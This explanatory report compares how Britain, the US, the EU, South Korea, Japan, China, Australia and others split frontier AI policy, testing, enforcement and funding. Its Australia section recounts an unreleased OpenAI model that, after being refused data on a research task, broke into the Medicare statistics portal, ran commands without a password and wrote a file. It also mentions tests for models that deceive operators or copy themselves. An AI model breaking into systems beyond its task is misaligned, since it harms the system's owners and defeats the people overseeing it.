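# How government science departments organise frontier AI safety policy

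## What does a science ministry do, and why did frontier AI safety start there?

A science ministry is a government department that pays for public research, sets national policy on science and technology, and funds and oversees the agencies that carry out that policy, without running them day to day. It does not normally license products or inspect companies, which is the job of regulators with powers granted by a legislature. Yet when governments began to worry about the dangers of the most capable AI systems, from 2023 onwards, several gave the subject to a science, technology or industry ministry. Britain moved first, with a small research team inside its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

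DSIT was a fairly typical science ministry. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created it in 2023 to help make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030, according to Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Funding research was a large part of its job. Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* reports that Vallance, a minister in the department, won a public research budget of £86 billion for the years 2026 to 2030. Of this, £38.6 billion was for UK Research and Innovation, the agency that distributes grants to universities and companies. DSIT was also responsible for AI policy until Andy Burnham's government broke it up in July 2026.

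A drug company needs the medicines regulator's approval to sell a new medicine in Britain. Nobody needed DSIT's approval to release an AI model, and DSIT officials could not require an AI company to show them one.

### Frontier AI, evaluations and safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, applied the term to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In October 2023 these were mainly very large transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government document that launched the country's testing body, acknowledged that the term was contested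 and extended the institute's scope to single-purpose systems that could do great harm.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may ask a model expert-level chemistry and biology questions and compare its answers with those of specialists. They may also use prompts to try to get around its safeguards, or check whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer. An evaluation produces a measurement, and under the definition the UK government adopted in 2023, it is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release. An outside body needs the developer's permission, called pre-deployment access, to evaluate a model before its public release.

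A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company might promise to hold back a model that gives real help with a biological weapon until stronger safeguards are in place. The developer can rewrite its framework unless a law prevents it.

### Four roles in government

Public bodies play four roles in frontier AI safety. The roles differ mostly in what a body can do about a model it considers a concern.

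A policy department advises ministers, writes strategies and drafts legislation, as DSIT did. A technical institute researches and tests models but cannot order a developer to do anything. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. If AISI finds that a model can plan a serious cyber-attack, it can only tell the developer and brief ministers.

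A regulator has legal power to demand information, set requirements and impose penalties. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine an online platform that breaks its duties under the Online Safety Act. An advisory body gives a government evidence or recommendations but takes no decisions. One example is the expert board that Britain appointed in 2023 to guide its first AI safety team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI; and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

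### From taskforce to institute

The British effort began mainly as a way to build national AI capability and encourage wide adoption of the technology, rather than as a safety programme. In April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems that learn from huge volumes of data and can do many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* compared the new body to the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic. The money was for computing infrastructure and public-service procurement, with safety and reliability as the condition of public trust.

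Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took over as chair in June. The department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report that, eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, up from Rajkumar's three. Combined years of experience are an odd measure of state capacity, but the team had grown, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety research groups. Hogarth announced the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the name reflected the team's role in evaluating risk.

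The taskforce, which Hogarth liked to describe as a start-up inside government, had a quite ordinary constitutional position. DSIT's most senior official answered for its spending, DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for its work, and the Treasury's usual controls applied. The only unusual feature was that Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary.

This history partly explains why frontier AI safety started in a science ministry. The first task was to build research capacity and encourage the use of a new technology, which is what such ministries are for. Testing for danger grew out of that programme, and by the autumn of 2023 DSIT already employed the scientists who could do it.

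Sunak then hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which the AI Safety Institute later described as an agreement that AI "poses significant risks". They also backed a scientific report on the state of the evidence, chaired by Bengio and without a mandate to recommend policy.

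On the second day Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It would test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which also quoted support from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute kept the taskforce's research and evaluations, while DSIT's policy officials took over the rest of its mission, which was to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen British capabilities. The ministry now contained both a technical institute and a policy department. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, provided the need persisted. By mid-2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

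### The case for learning before legislating

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

According to the launch document, developers were gaining the ability to build powerful systems faster than anyone was learning to make them safe. The companies that made the leading models ran most of the evaluations themselves, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Sunak added that the companies had an incentive to compete to build the best models quickest, so the public should not rely on them to assess their own models. Governments also needed to understand the technology better before they could develop effective rules. Some tests could only be run by governments. To judge whether a model would help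 someone make a biological weapon, for example, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and states guard that sort of knowledge closely.

The UK government therefore concluded that it needed a scientific body first, and then a regulatory framework informed by that body's findings. According to the document, the institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for any decision to release a model, and would never certify a system as safe.

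The point about secret knowledge is a strong reason for a state to employ its own testers, but not for leaving them dependent on permission, since a regulator with security-cleared staff would meet the need equally well. The point about understanding does support some delay. Evaluation methods were new in 2023 and officials were still working out their definitions, so a statute that fixed either might have become outdated. But ministers did not say how much understanding would be enough. They also did not address the obvious reply that a law can itself help officials learn. A duty on developers to report test results and incidents would have produced evidence without requiring officials to know beforehand which models were dangerous.

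Sunak does not seem to have considered the arrangement permanent. As he closed the summit, he said that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary in time but that this was the moment to move quickly without laws, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

### The change of name in 2025

The launch document listed four areas for the institute's early evaluations: misuse by criminals and hostile actors, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its work on effects on society. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence's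 science laboratory.

Kyle gave several reasons for the change. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and so should not be deciding what counts as bias. He also linked security to growth, arguing that businesses will adopt only tools they trust. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other DSIT programmes were dealing with discrimination. *AI Security Institute*, a ministerial statement (Kyle, 2025), described the name as a better fit for priorities the team had always had.

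That last claim is hard to reconcile with the record. The 2023 evaluation priorities explicitly included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and Sunak had promised work on "social harms like bias and misinformation". The institute may never have done much of this work, in which case the new name only made its description match what it already did, but ministers did not explain the change that way. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, yet the same release ruled bias out.

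Critics objected for opposing reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that there might now be nobody addressing a range of harms the government had undertaken to tackle. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, had led a cybersecurity firm's collaboration in 2023 with the taskforce that became the government's institute. She feared superficial checks in the name of security and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. DSIT had announced one such partnership on the day of the renaming, an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. Ayesha Bhatti, by contrast, argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*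 (2025) that the government's institute was still too focused on risk and should have become a centre for putting AI to use.

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, also offered a political explanation, that Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration. Days earlier, both countries had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had said at the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Meyer thought Kyle's talk of unleashing AI for growth sounded very similar. The parallels are suggestive but circumstantial evidence of a motive. Meyer was wrong, however, to suggest that the institute had stopped looking at loss of control. Kyle told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and in 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed control,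 alignment, autonomous behaviour and AI's influence on people's views among its research areas.

The narrower remit does follow one part of the founding argument. Only a state can test for some weapons risks, but a university can study bias in a hiring tool.

### What the plan assumed about developers

Under either name, the institute could do its work only if companies cooperated. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that the institute's research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Leading developers had pledged priority access to the taskforce, and ministers said they would seek the same for its successor. Ministers were also counting on developers to hand over models early enough and with few enough restrictions for a serious test, to let the institute share its findings, and to act on them. Kyle kept to this bargain in Munich when he assured companies that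 testing was "not a barrier to market access".

The plan also assumed that no other government would obstruct it, which mattered because Britain has no major developer of its own. By October 2026 that assumption looked less safe. The institute still had voluntary agreements and was testing new models, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also recounted reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Burnham took up AISI's warnings about AI systems that could improve themselves. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he responded by asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help.

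A government that takes on frontier AI safety has to decide which part of government should handle it. A ministry that works mainly on growth and research may handle an alarming test result differently from a security agency or a regulator. The government also has to decide whose advice to follow when its own scientists, outside academics and the companies disagree, and whether developers must comply. In 2023, Britain chose not to make compliance mandatory yet.

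## Which ministries handle frontier AI safety around the world?

Other governments copied Britain's institute more closely than the ministry that houses it. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the British body was the model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. But South Korea put its institute in a state research laboratory, Japan in an agency that promotes information technology, and Singapore in a university. The European Union gave the work to officials who can also fine companies.

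Ten of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists the members as the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. China and India are not listed. The members' powers vary. The EU's member can demand information from a developer, while Japan's cannot order a company to do anything.

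It is useful to separate four responsibilities in frontier AI safety: making policy, testing models, enforcing rules and providing funding. In late 2023, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held all of these except enforcement, which no one was responsible for.

### South Korea

South Korea gives one ministry almost all responsibility for AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) makes AI policy, funds research and industry, oversees the safety institute and enforces the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act merged 19 bills, according to the OECD (2026), and combines support for AI companies with duties of transparency, safety and accountability.

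The statute covers both purposes. The English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) has one chapter that provides for a presidential council on AI strategy, a policy centre and the safety institute, and another on developing the technology and fostering the industry. The council sits above the ministry and oversees policy, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the Act makes the science minister responsible for establishing or designating the policy centre and the institute.

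The institute, which predates the law, opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The ministry had decided to create it inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The newspaper's *'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens in Pangyo* reported that its remit covers the technical limitations of AI, misuse and loss of control, and that it signed an agreement with 24 companies, universities and research bodies at the opening. The institute can test and advise, but only the ministry can penalise a company.

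Far more money goes to promoting AI than has been announced for AI safety. South Korea set aside 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) for AI projects in 2026, nearly three times the previous year's amount, and plans to secure 260,000 advanced chips, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The government's 2027 plan would raise the ministry's total budget by 18.5%, to 29.6 trillion won (Money Today, 2026).

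The regulatory side started with much less. In April 2025, nine months before the Act took effect, a government-relations executive at a Korean technology company complained that a single official was drafting the detailed rules with a lawyer's help. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law* added that the ministry had created its AI policy division in 2019 with almost no new staff. The executive's company had an interest in the rules, and the executive objected that they were coming too slowly, not that they were too lenient. Still, the Stimson Center also judged the preparations during 2025 insufficient.

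### Japan

In Japan, the centre of government coordinates AI policy, and no single ministry is in charge of it. The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, created an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister, and the Cabinet Office runs the policy from day to day. The Act contains no fines. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted a first AI Basic Plan, which JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes as a strategy for faster adoption with trust and safety, not a regulatory code. The version Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) issued in July has four main strands: deploying AI, developing it, leading its governance and building a society around it.

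Japan's AI safety institute opened in February 2024. Its secretariat works inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-backed body under the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, who is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo, chairs the steering committee that handles its projects. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the defence, health and foreign ministries and the police, along with five research and technology organisations.

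Japan's AI Safety Institute had a staff of roughly 30 in December 2025, according to The Legal Wire. A draft of the Basic Plan called for doubling that number, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). Japan's Cabinet Office had already acknowledged that the institute's budget and workforce were far smaller than those of its British and American counterparts.

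The institute's published work reflects its size and position. It has produced guides to evaluation, red teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses), data quality and handling AI incidents, and it has industry working groups on healthcare and robotics. This work helps companies that build or use AI systems, which in Japan greatly outnumber those that train frontier models, but it does not provide an independent check on a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic before its release. The institute has some influence abroad because it leads the international network's work on joint testing.

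### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office is the only body among these ten that combines technical testing of frontier models with dedicated legal power over the companies that make them. It is part of the Commission's technology directorate, DG CONNECT, which also drafts digital policy and funds digital research. According to the Commission's page about the office, the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from developers, and impose sanctions. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules.

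The European AI Office also promotes AI. The data.europa.eu article *The European AI Office* lists its six units: regulation and compliance, AI safety, excellence in AI and robotics, AI for societal good, innovation and policy coordination, and health and life sciences. Only the first two are mainly about controlling risk. The article describes the office's mission as supporting the people who are building Europe's AI future.

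In 2026, after revelations about Anthropic's model Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that 40 of the 140 staff in the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety. She said that from August 2026 developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Until then the EU, much like Britain, relied on developers' goodwill. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but no European official could yet require it.

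Staffing has been the office's main weakness. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two employees had left for the British institute during 2025. It also compared the office's €46.5 million in funding with the British institute's initial £100 million. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because Britain's money was not set aside only for testing.

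The Commission already has its legal powers under the AI Act but is still recruiting people to use them. In July 2026 it invited applications from technologists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals for about 40 contract posts during 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the Act. It reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending in part on the outcome of negotiations over the EU's next long-term budget (European Commission, 2026).

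### China

China divides the work among three government bodies. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has the strongest enforcement powers and supervises online content, data and algorithms. In 2023 it issued interim measures on generative AI with six other bodies, including the science and industry ministries. A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Officials can inspect a service, require the company to explain its training data and order a suspension.

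This gives the Chinese state a control over release that Britain has never had. But it mostly covers the content a service might produce for the public rather than how dangerous the underlying model could become. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, however capable it is.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and sets rules on scientific ethics. Since December 2023 those rules have required a second review by outside experts for some sensitive projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and many technical standards. In a 2023 reorganisation it took over the science ministry's responsibility for turning advanced technology into industry, which further separated the promotion of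 AI companies from the funding of basic research.

In China, companies do much of the required testing themselves or hire others to do it, and the internet regulator reviews the results. State-backed laboratories, including an academy under the industry ministry, run their own evaluations. In February 2025 a group of universities and research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The association is a network of existing organisations and has no power over developers. Central and local governments fund the public research, and companies pay for their own assessments.

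### Canada, Singapore and India

Canada put its AI safety institute in its innovation, science and industry department in November 2024. Much of the research goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, which funds academic research. A bill that would have created an AI commissioner lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, which left the institute without a regulator to work alongside. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, puts the institute's funding at around A$50 million over five years.

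Singapore's digital ministry sets AI policy with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, an agency that develops the digital industry and regulates parts of it. Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance for frontier AI. Its safety institute is at Nanyang Technological University, where researchers work on testing methods and take part in joint exercises with other countries. By ADM+S's figures, the institute costs around A$11 million a year, about as much as Canada's.

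India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology handles AI and runs the IndiaAI Mission, which invests public money in computing, data and start-ups. In January 2025 the ministry announced a safety institute that would spread its research across universities and other partners. Hill (2025) reported that the mission's governance guidelines, published that November, were meant to encourage responsible adoption. The ministry also enforces India's general internet law, and in March 2024 it told platforms to get permission before offering untested AI models to the public. It dropped this requirement within two weeks, after technology companies objected.

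### Australia and the Medicare breach

In November 2025, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) announced an AI Safety Institute that would carry out technical assessments, work with foreign partners and publish research. The institute opened in early 2026. The government's national AI plan relied on consumer protection and other existing general laws while officials built up the expertise "to inform when and how to respond", in the words of the department's *Keep Australians safe*.

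In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese added an Office of AI to his own department to implement new national standards. The most detailed standards in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* covered the electricity and water that data centres use. The institute was to monitor and test models while the office oversaw the standards, but neither had authority over developers. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models".

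By then, an AI agent had broken into a government system. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for statistics about Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of its internal files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

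Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages show who knew about the breach and when. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* put them in order:

- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs.
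- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Agency staff found the message in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the vulnerability, rated its impact low, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.
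- **17 September:** Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of cybersecurity, briefed Gallagher's senior advisers.
- **19 September:** Gallagher's team told the prime minister's office. The AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator also learned of the breach that day.

The institute seems to have been an afterthought. On 19 September one of Gallagher's staff texted McDonald to ask whether his agency had involved it. He replied that it had not, because the first priority had been verifying and fixing the problem. The staff member suggested sending the institute some advice on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Kate Conroy, who runs the institute, then contacted McDonald about the incident.

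His priorities made sense for a faulty server. But in this incident, a model on a routine research task had decided to break in, and the institute was the only public body set up to study such behaviour. Telling the institute sooner would have made little difference to the total delay. The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to send the email, and the government took the last nine.

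A parliamentary inquiry had meanwhile begun to ask OpenAI about its share of the delay. Parliament had appointed a joint select committee on 20 August to examine AI's risks and whether existing law is adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee's hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have reported sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting, and CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*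 reported that they acknowledged they could choose whether to notify.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a separate rapid review, and this time the AI Safety Institute took part from the start, under the department's *Terms of Reference*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is only that the government "consider" a mandatory scheme. Prime Minister Albanese went further and said that companies would have to report.

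He also announced an AI safety regulator with power to conduct independent evaluations and impose financial penalties. It would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government has not yet set the penalties and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Reporting is voluntary for now.

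### The arrangements side by side

| Place | Who makes policy | Who tests models | Who can enforce | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | DSIT until July 2026, other departments since | AI Security Institute, with developers' permission | No frontier AI regulator | Central government, about £66 million a year for the institute |
| United States | White House and federal departments | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | No federal frontier AI regulator; some states have laws | Federal budget |
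| South Korea | Science ministry, under a presidential council | AI Safety Institute, in a state laboratory | Science ministry | Mainly the science ministry |
| Japan | Cabinet Office and a headquarters under the prime minister | AI Safety Institute, which mostly develops methods and guides | No body with power to fine developers under the AI Promotion Act | National budget |
| European Union | European Commission, through DG CONNECT | AI Office | AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other rules | EU budget |
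| China | Internet regulator, science ministry and industry ministry | Companies, their contractors and state-backed laboratories | Mainly the internet regulator | Government for public research, companies for their own assessments |
| Canada | Innovation, science and industry department | AI Safety Institute | No frontier AI regulator | Federal budget, about A$50 million over five years for the institute |
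| Australia | Industry and science department, and the Office of AI | AI Safety Institute | No frontier AI regulator yet; legislation planned for 2027 | Federal budget |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry | AI Safety Institute and partner universities | The same ministry, under general internet law | IndiaAI Mission |
| Singapore | Digital ministry and its media and technology agency | AI Safety Institute, at a university | No frontier AI regulator | Government, about A$11 million a year for the institute |

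The budgets are not strictly comparable, because some cover one year and others several, and an institute inside a university or state laboratory can use equipment and staff that do not appear in its own accounts. Even so, Britain's budget is much larger than most of the others. ADM+S puts Britain's allocation in its 2025 spending review at around A$460 million, more than nine times Canada's five-year total. A small institute can study methods and join international exercises, but it will struggle to examine each new model from several developers in the weeks before release.

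### What each arrangement makes easy and hard

An industry or science department can set up an institute quickly because it needs no new law, already funds researchers, and is familiar to companies. Australia's institute opened within months of its announcement. But other parts of government have no strong reason to involve such an institute. Services Australia told the intelligence agency about the Medicare breach on the day it confirmed the vulnerability, and the institute heard four days later. Officials were used to reporting cyber incidents to the intelligence agency, but not to a new research body in another department. A duty to notify the institute would fix much of this without moving it.

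Central coordination is meant to solve that sort of problem. Japan's council brings together ministries that would each see a different part of a serious incident, and a prime minister's office can settle disputes between them. But a council does not provide testers, and although Japan's includes twelve ministries and agencies, the country's institute had about 30 people. A central office also does not guarantee that news reaches the top. Australia's Office of AI was already two months old when OpenAI's email arrived, and the prime minister's office still waited nine days for the news. The Office of AI had been set up to deliver standards, not to handle incidents, so this is weak evidence against central coordination, but it does suggest that someone needs the specific job of passing on warnings.

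China's division of labour gives each body a task it knows well, and the internet regulator has years of practice in making technology companies comply. But a danger can go unaddressed when it doesn't fit clearly within any one of the three bodies' responsibilities. For example, a model that helps someone design a weapon is partly a matter of research, industry and public security. The strictest checks apply to services offered to the public, so they come too late to prevent an accident during internal testing, such as the one that caused the Medicare breach.

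The EU's directorate can turn a worrying result into a legal order more easily because its technical staff and lawyers work in the same office. The lawyers can demand more information or corrective measures without first asking another ministry. But the directorate needs enough technical staff to notice problems. Its forty safety staff have to follow every major developer, and the Commission competes with companies and the British institute to hire such people. An office that can impose sanctions also has to document its tests well enough to defend them in court, which takes longer than privately warning a developer.

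Nearly all of these arrangements create a conflict between promoting AI and policing it, most plainly in South Korea. Its science ministry supports the development of Korean foundation models and would also have to penalise their developers for breaking the law. A minister who has promised growth has a reason to delay a penalty or accept a company's interpretation of an ambiguous test. The conflict is milder in the EU, where the AI Office's promotional units and its enforcers answer to the same directorate. In Australia, cybersecurity agencies argued that the country should let frontier AI companies train models there so that the government would gain "access and influence". The government would then be seeking investment from the same companies it was scrutinising.

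There is a reasonable case for having one ministry both fund AI and oversee its safety. The ministry that funds AI knows the companies and employs people who understand the technology. It also has to deal with the consequences of a bad rule, which a separate safety regulator could ignore. Even with a separate regulator, the cabinet must still choose between growth and caution. But separation makes that choice more visible, because someone has to overrule a regulator that wants to act, whereas a ministry can quietly decide not to act.

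Japan had this problem with nuclear power. Its industry ministry both promoted the industry and housed the nuclear safety agency until the Fukushima disaster of 2011, after which parliament created a separate regulator. Inspecting AI models is very different from inspecting nuclear plants, and there is no comparable record of an AI ministry suppressing a warning. South Korea's law has been in force only since January 2026, and the arrangement will face a harder test when the ministry has to decide whether to penalise a company whose model it helped to fund.

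## How does the United States split the work between science and security agencies?

The United States, like Britain, first gave frontier AI testing to a science agency. In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the main decision about new models to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that spies on foreign communications and protects classified government networks. The director now decides which models are good enough at hacking to warrant a government review before release. The government's AI scientists kept their testing agreements with developers.

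### From NIST to CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It keeps the reference standards that let laboratories compare their results, and it writes technical guidance that companies mostly follow by choice. NIST cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a product. During the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the Biden administration announced that NIST would house a US AI Safety Institute.

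Testing a model for dangerous abilities is largely a measurement problem, because two testers can get very different results from the same model. NIST had also recently published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, so some of its staff already knew the subject. NIST's lack of regulatory power probably helped too. A company may show an unreleased model more readily to a standards agency than to one that can punish it, and the administration did not have to ask Congress to create a regulator.

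The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the early-access programme in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*.

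Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four months after Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name. CAISI was to focus on national security risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and to be AI companies' main government contact for voluntary testing. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July, also asked it to develop evaluation guidelines for federal agencies.

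CAISI was in poor shape when the first emergency came in April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Dean Ball, a former White House official who had contributed to the Action Plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI had just hired a head with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that senior officials fired him within days. Citing other people's reporting, Ball added that the rest of the staff had spent much of the period after the announcement under a stop-work order that forbade them even to communicate with other agencies. Without a settled leader, CAISI was unlikely to win an argument with the NSA about who should test the next model.

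Replacing lost experts is slow. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that the government fails to compete with industry because of pay caps, long hiring procedures and rules that make recruits sell their investments. This criticism comes from a think tank close to Trump.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump postponed Executive Order 14409 in May 2026 and signed it on 2 June (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026). The signed order shortened the period to 30 days. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the security agencies must consult.

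The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three departments in charge: the Treasury; the Defense Department, acting through the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

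1. It asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
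4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before everyone else has it.

Only hacking ability determines whether a model is covered. The order sets no threshold itself, and the benchmark that determines one is classified. A model that was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the scheme even if it could help design a pathogen or deceived its operators. The 30 days end before the first partner receives the model, so the public could wait much longer for its release.

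The order does not name a laboratory to run the tests. The three departments must consult NIST's director, among other officials, but the text does not mention CAISI. The Congressional Research Service found that the order left unclear who would do the technical work and relied on money Congress had already approved for other purposes. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

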